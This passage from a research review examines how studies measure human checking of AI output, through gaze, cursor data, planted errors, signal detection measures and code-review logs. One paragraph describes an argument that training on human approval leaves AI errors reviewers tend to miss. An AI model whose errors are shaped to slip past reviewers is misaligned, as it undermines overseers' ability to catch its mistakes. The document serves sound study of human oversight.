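The extra time also doesn't show that the reviews were better, because Khojah and colleagues did not score whether reviewers found more of the inserted faults in labeled code. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed, which may have made some of them less careful. An earlier eye-tracking study that they cite, by Chandrika and colleagues, found that longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. But people who have spotted a bug naturally keep looking at it, so longer fixation can be a result of finding the bug as well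 as a cause.

The label may account for some of the extra time. It was several comment lines giving the tool's name, a date and the prompt, and the editor highlighted the whole segment. The paper does not specify whether looks at the comment lines counted toward the total. The prompt above the six-line segment was 14 words long, so reading it could take up much of the extra 5 seconds, though it explains the extra 15 seconds on the longer segment less well. The highlighting could also have attracted attention regardless of what the label said. A similar label naming a human author would have helped separate these effects from the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code.

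In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labeled and unlabeled code in the same way. The other 12 said they had looked for different things in each. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency in the labeled code, and those who trusted it less concentrated on its logic. Khojah and colleagues found no gaze pattern that consistently distinguished the people who changed their criteria from those who didn't. Two reviewers can look at the same line for the same time, one checking whether the variable has a sensible name and the other whether the calculation is right.

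### Longer looks and better repairs

Tang and colleagues measured how well people dealt with errors. Their 28 participants, mostly students, worked on three small Java projects containing code generated by Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, and participants had 20 minutes per project to find and fix them. A random half of the participants were told that the code came from Copilot. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 later said they had not realized it.

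Participants who knew where the code came from fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group. They also had longer total fixation times, at 254 seconds per project compared with 207, but it is hard to say whether the extra looking led to the extra fixes. The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more often during the repairs, which could have helped them fix bugs that both groups had noticed. The researchers scored successful repairs, not detection, and did not report whether the individuals who looked longest fixed the most bugs.

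The difference in fixation time barely reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050), and several other results, including the one for Copilot use, met only a looser threshold of 0.10. With 14 people in each group and roughly two dozen comparisons, a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

One of the gaze results is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. But they report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments in the informed group (0.233 against 0.179), which would mean that this group spent relatively less time on comments. Both ratios would also mean that people spent more than four times as long on comments as on code, which seems unlikely in a debugging task. The researchers may have labeled the ratio the wrong way round, in which case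 the figures would support their conclusion.

### Time on page, scrolling and cursor position

Few people outside laboratories work in front of an eye tracker, so researchers and companies often use cheaper measures. The simplest is time on page, which needs only two timestamps. It gives an upper limit on how long someone spent reading the page, but not the actual reading time. A minimum reading time for permission prompts would have the same weakness, since it would guarantee only that the prompt stayed on the screen for that long.

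Scrolling data also helps show which parts of an answer appeared on screen. If a person never scrolled past the first half of a long answer, they can't have read the second half in that window. A person who scrolled to the end may have read everything or may have been looking for the conclusion. A short answer that fits on the screen produces no scrolling data.

Cursor position might be a better substitute for gaze if people moved the cursor with their eyes. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice while software recorded cursor position and estimated gaze through the workers' own webcams, about ten times a second. Webcam tracking is less precise than laboratory equipment, and the researchers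 accepted a calibration accuracy of 70% to avoid excluding too many people.

Cursor and gaze were strongly correlated for medium and long answers but only weakly for short ones. Chang and colleagues attribute the strong correlation to scrolling, since people had to move the cursor into the text box to see the rest of the answer. The cursor was therefore least informative for short answers, which also lacked scrolling data. The weak correlation for short answers may be partly due to webcam tracking errors, because an error of a few lines matters more in a short text.

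Even the strong correlation does not mean that people were looking at the words under the cursor. Both the cursor and the eyes tend to start near the top of a long answer and end near the bottom, so their positions would be correlated even if one trailed the other by a paragraph. Cursor position may be good enough for estimating how far someone has read, but it can't establish whether they looked at a particular wrong date.

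Chang and colleagues studied which answers people prefer, not whether they check them. When participants saw two answers side by side, a model that used cursor and gaze data predicted their preference correctly 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. The researchers say the timing data helped because people tend to spend longer on the answer they like. A long reading time may therefore be a sign of approval rather than checking. The task also required at least three questions and at least 90 seconds per topic, so the times do not show how long people would have read by choice.

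### The same sixty seconds

Suppose a chatbot's answer says that a bridge opened in 1932. An excerpt from the cited source, shown beside the answer, says that builders completed the arch in 1932 and that the bridge opened in 1934. Three people each have the page open for 60 seconds. Everything fits on the screen, so nobody scrolls, and nobody touches the mouse. One person compares the answer with the excerpt, another can't work out what the excerpt means, and the third has gone to answer the door. The table uses invented numbers to show what each measure could contribute.

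| What the person is doing | Time on page | Total fixation duration | Transitions between answer and excerpt | Reply when asked which opening year the source gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking carefully | 60 s | 50 s | 12 | 1934 |
| Confused by the excerpt | 60 s | 50 s | 10 | "Not sure" |
| Away from the screen | 60 s | 4 s | 0 | "Not sure" |

Time on page is the same for the person who left and the two who are reading, and a record of which tab was active would not distinguish them either. Gaze data show who left, and a webcam that only detects whether someone is facing the screen would probably show this too. A still cursor would not, because the two readers have not moved the mouse either.

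Gaze data do not reliably distinguish the careful reader from the confused one, because both look at the text for most of the minute and go back and forth between the answer and the excerpt. The researcher could tell them apart by asking afterward which opening year the source gives, since the confused reader could answer correctly only by luck. The researcher could also check whether each reader accepts or rejects the chatbot's date. A confused reader might reject it by guessing, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with several answers, including some that are correct.

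## How many planted errors do people catch?

The share of planted errors that people catch varies widely between experiments. In Müller and colleagues' first chocolate experiment, people reported about three quarters of the defects that the AI had missed. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found that medical students caught only 22% of dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to flag them. The rate depends on the kind of error, how common errors are and what the AI tells people, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the experiment's design.

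### Why researchers plant errors

A researcher has to know which outputs are wrong to calculate a detection rate, but in everyday use nobody knows this. If a doctor signs an AI-drafted note without changing it, either the note was right or the doctor missed a mistake.

Someone could label the errors in the notes afterward, but this is slow. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, a program that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and physicians evaluated 356 of them. The evaluations would also have left out any error the physician overlooked.

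Some natural errors are also rare. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues found two hallucinations per 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that rate, collecting 50 hallucinations would take about 2,500 summaries, and experts would have to compare each one with the patient's record. Omissions were much more common, at 25 per 100.

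The error rate here also depends on whether one counts sentences or notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes. If hallucinations occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

As models improve, researchers need to search through more output to find each natural error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that better accuracy also makes the remaining errors easier to miss, so checking can take more work. It infers this from studies of human inspectors, not from measurements of people reading AI output.

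Researchers who plant errors don't have to search for them. They know where each error is, and can show the same one to many participants and show others the same passage without it. But planted errors are artificial, and small decisions about how to make them can change the result.

### Designing the errors

Anyone planting errors has to choose what kind to use. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers rather than people, but its errors would also suit human readers. In one example, the researchers changed a "2.25× speed-up" in a manuscript to 2.5× and left the original figure in the results. In another, they changed a claim that a method performed about as well as earlier ones to say that it consistently beat them. A careful reader could catch either error by comparing parts of the manuscript. By contrast, a wrong opening date for a bridge, with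 no source beside it, tests whether people look outside the text.

Expertise also matters more for some types of error than for others. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a test in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification with three planted errors. Only the programmer noticed a security flaw that would let attackers tamper with a database. All three noticed an ethical problem, and nobody fully identified a logical contradiction. Three people are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but an average across the errors would clearly have hidden these differences.

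Planted errors also need to be plausible. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. If a researcher's false sentence is shorter or clumsier than the sentences around it, participants may flag it for its style. Asking them to explain what is wrong helps show whether they caught the error itself.

The position of an error matters because people don't always read to the end. If all the errors are in the last paragraph, a low detection rate may show only that participants stopped early. Lyell and colleagues randomized the position of the dangerous medicine in each list.

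Researchers also have to decide how many errors to plant. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw one, three or five AI errors, on either easy or hard tasks, and then bid to use the AI. The researchers expected bids to be lower after more errors, and lower still when the errors were on easy tasks. If people do react this way, someone who has caught four errors will probably be more suspicious of the next answer than someone who has caught none.

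Finally, researchers choose whether to warn participants about errors. A general warning may do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. Telling people that a text contains errors and asking them to find those errors is a much stronger warning, because it turns the task into proofreading. The study then measures how many errors people can catch when they try, which may be far more than they catch when they just want an answer.

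### Detection rates and false alarms

A person can catch every planted error by flagging everything. Researchers therefore need to include correct outputs as well, and record how often people flag those by mistake. Signal detection theory combines the detection rate (H) and the false alarm rate (F) into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

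In the theory, each output gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The standard version assumes that the impressions in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. The reviewer flags any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, so a higher value means the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which is positive for a reviewer reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

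The table compares two imaginary reviewers, and shows what would happen if each saw 100 outputs of which 10 were wrong.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 |

Ben catches more errors, but he is worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If Ana lowered her threshold until she also flagged half of the right outputs, she would catch about 94% of the wrong ones, according to the theory. Ben might still be the better choice where a missed error is disastrous and a false alarm wastes a minute. But a study that reported only detection rates would make him look more skilled than Ana.

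The formulas stop working when someone catches every planted error or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials the rate is based on. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) used this correction in a meta-analysis. With it, a person who catches all five planted errors gets a detection rate of 0.90, and one who catches all 20 gets 0.975. If both have the same false alarm rate, the second person's d′ will be about 0.7 higher just because the test was longer.

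Planted errors have to be hard enough that people miss some of them. If everyone catches every error, people's scores can differ only through false alarms. This happened with AI models in an experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). Every model correctly identified all the word pairs it had generated itself, so any difference in d′ between models came from false alarms alone.

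### Medical students and wrong alerts

Lyell and colleagues' experiment can measure both kinds of mistake. They asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients on simulated software. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. A panel including doctors and pharmacists helped develop the cases, and a clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

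For three patients, the software gave no support. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it did not flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers randomly assigned the cases to these conditions. They told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always double-check them in the software's built-in drug reference.

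The table gives the results across all levels of difficulty. The share caught is 100% minus the paper's miss rate, and the d′ values are calculated by applying the formula to the pooled percentages.

| Software support | Dangerous medicines caught | Safe medicines withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 7.4% | 1.47 |
| Correct alerts | 91.7% | 5.3% | 3.00 |
| Missed error and false alert | 22.2% | 64.3% | −1.13 |

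A negative d′ means that students withheld the safe medicine more often than the dangerous one. Carelessness alone would bring d′ toward zero, but these students tended to follow the software. They missed 77.8% of errors with wrong support and 49.1% with none. The paper describes this as "28.7% more", but the difference is 28.7 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms.

The design can't show how much of that came from the software missing the error and how much from the false alert, because the two always occurred together. Each case contained exactly one dangerous medicine. Students who withheld the flagged medicine may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking, as many of Müller and colleagues' participants seem to have done after inspecting a misplaced box. A condition in which the software missed the error without raising any alert would have separated the two explanations.

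The study measured the last step of a check, which is whether students prescribed the medicine. Some who prescribed it may have looked it up and misunderstood the entry. Others checked successfully and overrode a false alert, noting that the drug reference listed no such interaction.

The 22% is also specific to these students. Only seven had previous training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. Even without misleading support, they missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines. Experienced doctors might catch more, although they might also rely on their own hospital's alerts. The students had less reason to be careful than they would on a ward, because no patient could be harmed.

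### Messages, notes and chatbot answers

Studies of AI-drafted text in medicine often measure how much clinicians edit, which is a poor substitute for a detection rate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots with real messages, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The studies commonly measured edit distance, meaning how much of the text changed. But the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so many edits may have been cuts. A doctor could cut two friendly sentences, leave in a wrong dose, and still appear in the data to have reviewed the message.

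Other studies compare the AI's draft with a correct version, which shows how often the AI is wrong but not whether anyone would notice. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 items (2%) incorrectly in a test. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, and one recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies". Researchers could plant copies of these errors in other notes and count how many of them clinicians catch. The errors would be realistic, and the researchers would control their number and placement.

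Experiments with chatbots are closer to the planted-error design. In a 2025 experiment by Pak and colleagues (included in Blanchard and colleagues' review), participants took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that gave some correct answers and some hallucinated ones. The researchers scored participants' sensitivity and response bias, so they could distinguish people who recognized hallucinations from people who distrusted everything. Kim and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers in their experiment with "Theta", but they reported which answers people submitted, not how many errors participants detected.

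People catch more errors when they know where to look. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Someone who knows that an AI scribe often confuses combination medicines can compare those entries with the prescription, whereas a general warning doesn't show them which entries to check first.

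Studies can also let the AI make its own mistakes. Bean and colleagues, also in the review, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked some of them to use real language models. These participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models alone did so in 94.9%. The gap does not measure how often people catch errors, because the final answer does not show whether a participant received a wrong reply after leaving out symptoms or ignored a correct one.

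Detection rates for code are similarly hard to compare. In Tang and colleagues' study, programmers repaired 44.6% or 57.7% of Copilot's bugs, depending on whether they knew where the code came from, but a person can notice a bug without fixing it. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their labeled code but did not score whether participants found them.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a reviewer has missed. Suppose a researcher plants 20 errors in a set of AI-written summaries. The reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 9 errors that the AI made by itself. The reviewer found 60% of the planted errors. If they also found 60% of the natural ones, the summaries contained 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 natural errors, of which 6 are still there. In general:

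natural errors ≈ natural errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

Biologists use similar reasoning when they tag some of the fish in a lake and check what share of a later catch is tagged.

The estimate of 15 is rough. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%, which would put the number of natural errors between about 12 and 23. Chance variation in how many natural errors the reviewer found would widen that range. Planting 100 errors would narrow the range, but might make the summaries so unreliable that the reviewer would read them differently.

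In *To Err Is Human* (2025), the reviewer was an AI tool that looked for mistakes in published AI papers. In a sample of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, of which human researchers confirmed 263. It also found 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. They conclude only that the tool may undercount, but the formula would put the total at about 438 mistakes (263 / 0.60), or 7.3 per paper instead of 4.4. Using all 316 flags would have inflated the estimate, because 53 were false alarms.

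The tool found 66.7% of the planted mistakes in formulas and 53.8% of those in cross-references. If a larger share of natural mistakes than planted ones are in cross-references, using a single overall detection rate will underestimate the number of natural mistakes. Estimating each type separately is safer, although each estimate then uses fewer planted mistakes.

Both calculations assume that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to find. If the reviewer of the summaries found only 30% of the natural errors, the 9 they found would imply a total of 30, twice the original estimate. This wouldn't be visible in the catch rate for planted errors, which measures only how easy those errors are to find.

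Planted errors may look authentic without being typical of the real errors they are meant to represent. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to write programs containing the kinds of mistakes that students make. Annotators took 83.7% of these programs for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But the artificial errors were mostly neat, single mistakes in a condition or a boundary value, while the real ones were more varied and harder to classify. The study did not test which kind is easier to catch.

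*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect natural AI errors to be harder to find than planted ones. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Errors invented by researchers haven't been filtered this way. The argument is theoretical and its strength depends on the task, but it suggests that studies using planted errors will more often underestimate than overestimate how many AI errors people miss.

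### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for an object among others, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the first such experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

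Targets are often even rarer outside the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America. Radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too.

When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one and tend to stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image and decided more quickly that nothing was there.

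Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%), taken from 29 publications. The criterion, c, was about 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence. Sensitivity, d′, did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies, which can be a sign of publication bias. The meta-analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they lacked usable data.

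A change in the criterion alone can greatly change the detection rate. Suppose Ana keeps her d′ of 1.54. With c at 0, she would catch 78% of errors and wrongly flag 22% of correct outputs. With c at 1, she would catch 41% and wrongly flag 4%, even though she could tell errors from correct outputs equally well in both cases.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labeling items also missed more targets when targets were rarer. Combining more people's judgments reduced misses in almost every condition, but not in one where 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. This is to be expected from a majority vote, because if three people each independently have a 55% chance of missing an error, the majority will miss it about 57% of the time.

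The effect may be weaker for AI output than for suitcases. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some related tasks without feedback, people broadened their idea of what counted as a target as targets became rare, and so flagged more. Chatbot users seldom find out whether they judged an answer correctly, so they may behave more like the people in those tasks. Reading a paragraph also differs from scanning an image because the reader often has to know something about the subject to recognize an error.

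### When half the answers are wrong

In many experiments on AI use, the AI is wrong far more often than in the studies of clinical summaries. Kim and colleagues made half of their chatbot answers wrong, as did Yazan and colleagues, and Müller and colleagues' AI was wrong 30% of the time. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the students had heard that the software was highly accurate, but it was wrong for half of the patients it gave support for.

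If the prevalence effect applies, participants in these experiments probably caught a larger share of the errors, and rejected a larger share of the correct answers, than they would if the AI were wrong 2% of the time. Such experiments can therefore overstate both how well people catch errors and how often they reject good advice.

But people could still catch a larger share of errors in ordinary use than in such an experiment. Participants may be less careful than they would be at work, because nothing depends on the answer, or they may know less about the subject than ordinary users do. Without feedback, they also learn the error rate only from the errors they notice. Someone who accepts four false answers may think the chatbot has been right each time, so the high error rate is unlikely to make them more suspicious.

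In visual search, prevalence affects the criterion more than it affects sensitivity (d′). If the same is true of reading, d′ from an experiment is probably a better guide to everyday use than the detection rate. Researchers could test this by giving different groups the same planted errors among different numbers of correct answers.

When errors are rare, however, experiments need many outputs. At a 2% error rate, a participant would have to read 500 outputs to encounter 10 errors. Researchers could instead give 200 people 50 outputs each, with one error per person. If about 60% of them caught it, the margin of error for the group would be around seven percentage points. But each person's detection rate would be either 0% or 100%, so researchers could learn little about who checks well.

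Planting errors in real work also raises the error rate, which can be useful. Many countries require airport security systems to insert images of fake weapons into scans of some passengers' bags and to notify screeners immediately when they catch one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method with students who searched for letters on a screen. Adding trials with planted targets, followed by feedback, helped the students find a larger share of the rare targets in the other trials. In one experiment, that share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

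However, the improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In another of their experiments, students looked for both a T and an O, and for some students every planted target was the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If people reviewing AI output respond the same way, planting errors will distort the estimate of how many errors they missed. Suppose reviewers get used to planted wrong dates and catch 80% of them, but the AI's natural errors are missing caveats, and reviewers catch only 40% of those. The formula would then give half the true number of natural errors.

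## Do logs of accepted code show whether it was checked?

Logs of accepted code don't show whether anyone checked it. When a programmer accepts a suggestion from an AI tool, the software records the keystroke and may later record whether the code has changed. But the programmer presses the same key whether they have read every line or none. Companies designed these measures to learn whether programmers find a tool useful, not whether they check its suggestions.

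### Acceptance, persistence and edits

GitHub Copilot shows its suggestions as grey text at the cursor. The programmer presses a key (usually tab) to accept one, and rejects it by pressing escape or by typing something else. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, defined several measures based on these events:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

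persistence rate = accepted suggestions unchanged after X seconds ÷ suggestions accepted

fuzzy persistence rate = accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after X seconds ÷ suggestions accepted

They set X at 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. They counted a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance from the current code was less than 33%, presumably of its length. They measured edit distance as the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

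The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. If Copilot suggests `for i in range(1, n):` and the loop should start at 0, the programmer can fix the bug by replacing one of the 21 characters. That is a distance of about 5%, so the suggestion still counts as mostly unchanged. But changing `i += 1` to `index += 1` adds four characters to the original six, which is well over the threshold, even though the new name doesn't change what the program does.

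Suppose a tool shows a programmer 1,000 suggestions. The programmer accepts 300, and 240 of those are unchanged after ten minutes. The acceptance rate is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%, and the persistence rate is 240 ÷ 300 = 80%. These figures could describe someone who read all 1,000 suggestions, accepted the 300 best and fixed bugs in 60 of them. They could also describe someone who read none, accepted whatever appeared when they paused, and later renamed variables in 60 of them. The 700 rejections don't distinguish these two programmers, because the first may have read and dismissed the suggestions while the second kept typing.

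### Measures of usefulness

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub wanted to know which measure best matched how productive Copilot's users felt. In early 2022, they emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage data from about the same four weeks. Respondents rated 12 statements about their productivity and satisfaction, which the researchers averaged into one score.

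Acceptance rate, which was 27% overall, had the strongest correlation with this score (0.24). The persistence rates all had weaker correlations, generally more so over longer periods. Ziegler and colleagues had included persistence because programmers spend time reviewing a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, then more time deleting it. Even acceptance rate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). People who like Copilot may also accept more suggestions and give higher ratings, whether or not the suggestions help them.

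Feeling productive is also an unreliable sign of being productive. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, about half of them with AI tools allowed. Developers estimated afterward that AI had reduced their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools and tasks differed from those in the Copilot survey, so the size of the error may not be the same there. Still, a measure that tracks people's impression of their own speed could rate a tool highly for suggestions that they accept quickly and have to repair later.

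Later researchers defined acceptance more strictly. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 10,696 users of a tool that writes Ansible, a language for automating IT work. They compared each accepted suggestion with the version the user kept, and counted the suggestion as "strongly accepted" only if the user had edited less than half of it and had not changed any critical part. The strong acceptance rate was 49.08%.

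This is higher than Copilot's 27% despite the stricter rule, but Lightspeed makes a suggestion after the user describes a task and presses enter, while Copilot predicts what the programmer wants whenever they pause. People are more likely to accept a suggestion they have just asked for.

Strong acceptance is a sensible measure of usefulness, but it can fall when people check more. Each Ansible task names a module, which determines the action the computer performs. If a user notices that a suggestion names the wrong module and corrects it, the suggestion no longer counts as strongly accepted, provided the module is a critical part of the suggestion. If the user leaves the wrong module in place without reading it, the suggestion still counts.

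Lightspeed also had a feature that could have provided better evidence of checking. After accepting a suggestion, users could open a panel showing similar code from the training data and its source. Opening the panel sent a request to the server, much like a click on a chatbot's sources. But Sahoo and colleagues set out to study when people used the tool, whether they came back, and what they accepted and edited, not how often they opened the panel.

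Some researchers treat acceptance as evidence that the code is good. Ng, Fauzi and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development*, report a 22% acceptance rate among 70 developers in a Copilot pilot run by Singapore's government technology agency. They interpret a higher rate as a sign that users find the suggestions accurate, useful and reliable. The rate was about 30% for Terraform code and 5% for Java. Copilot may have been worse at Java, or the Java programmers may have been harder to please or read the suggestions more carefully.

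### What happens between the keystrokes

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examines what programmers were doing between the events in Copilot's log. The researchers gave 21 people at a large company up to about 20 minutes to complete a coding task, which took them 12 minutes on average. Immediately afterward, each participant watched a recording of their screen, divided into segments at each logged event, and labeled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, or thinking about or verifying a suggestion. The researchers call these activities CodeRec User Programming States (CUPS).

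Participants spent an average of 22.4% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. This share varied a lot between people (standard deviation 13 percentage points). Participants did some of the verifying after accepting a suggestion, so the time between a suggestion's appearance and its acceptance would not have included it. Compared with existing measures, the labels nearly doubled the researchers' estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with the tool.

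Participants labeled 61 segments as "deferring thought", meaning that they had accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it and planned to return to it. Some accepted the code so they could see it in color instead of grey. Others were waiting for the rest of the code, because Copilot often suggested one line at a time. In one example, Copilot suggested a line that called `cost`, a function that did not exist until a later suggestion supplied it, so a programmer could not have judged the line properly before accepting it.

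The probability that programmers would later edit an accepted suggestion was 0.18 when they had verified it before accepting it and 0.53 when they had deferred checking. Someone who checks before accepting will therefore have a higher persistence rate than someone who accepts first and checks later. A programmer who never checks could also have a high rate, at least until the code fails.

The labels come closer to measuring checking than the log does, but they depend on memory and judgment. Each segment could have only one label, so a brief check followed by typing would count as typing. "Thinking about" a suggestion and "verifying" it shared a label, although a person can think about a suggestion without testing whether it is right. Of the 21 participants, 11 had never used Copilot, so they may have spent more time on its suggestions than regular users would. Mozannar and colleagues did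 not examine whether the checks found the errors.

METR's researchers also used screen recordings, but labeled them themselves. They went through 143 hours of recordings from the trial, 29% of the developers' total working time, and noted what the developers were doing to within about ten seconds. A recording shows when someone scrolls through generated code, runs a test or looks something up, while a count of accepted suggestions doesn't. But if a function stays on the screen for half a minute, the recording doesn't show whether the developer was reading it. An eye tracker could at least show where they were looking.

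The 19% slowdown doesn't measure checking either, because developers could have spent the extra time writing instructions, waiting for the AI, or reviewing and repairing its code. They averaged five years' experience with their projects, which had strict standards for new code, so they probably checked more carefully than most people who use AI to program.

### From suggestions to pull requests

Coding agents can write an entire change and submit it as a pull request, so accepting code now often means approving hundreds of lines at once. The hosting site records who reviewed each pull request, what they wrote, and when someone merged it. These records are better evidence of checking than a log of when people pressed tab to accept a suggestion, because reviewers are supposed to check the code.

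*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

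Human review declined, and AI review tools took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the increase in code that went without human review, because the total was also growing. If the volume grew 3.1-fold while the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold. By the same calculation, the number that received a human comment rose by about two thirds. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment.

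A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, and one who leaves a comment may have noticed only a badly chosen name. But reviewers had twice the load, and nearly all of the growth in their reviews was approvals without comment, so they probably gave the average pull request less attention.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. This doesn't rule out a decline in review over time, because a comparison within each month can't detect a decline that affects both kinds of pull request. The extra 20% is also elapsed time, so a pull request that sat in a queue for a day would look the same as one that someone studied all day.

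Merge times and comment counts also give conflicting evidence of scrutiny in open-source projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than humans', but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. The faster merging suggests that agents' code got less scrutiny, while the comment counts suggest the opposite for most agents. Neither difference is necessarily due to scrutiny, since people may give agents simpler tasks or need more comments to explain what they want changed.

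Even the share of pull requests that receive no review depends on how researchers count. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers closed most pull requests written by humans and AI together without any explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project and found that the median project merged almost none without review. The studies covered different projects, but a few large projects that skip review could also produce a high overall rate without affecting the median.

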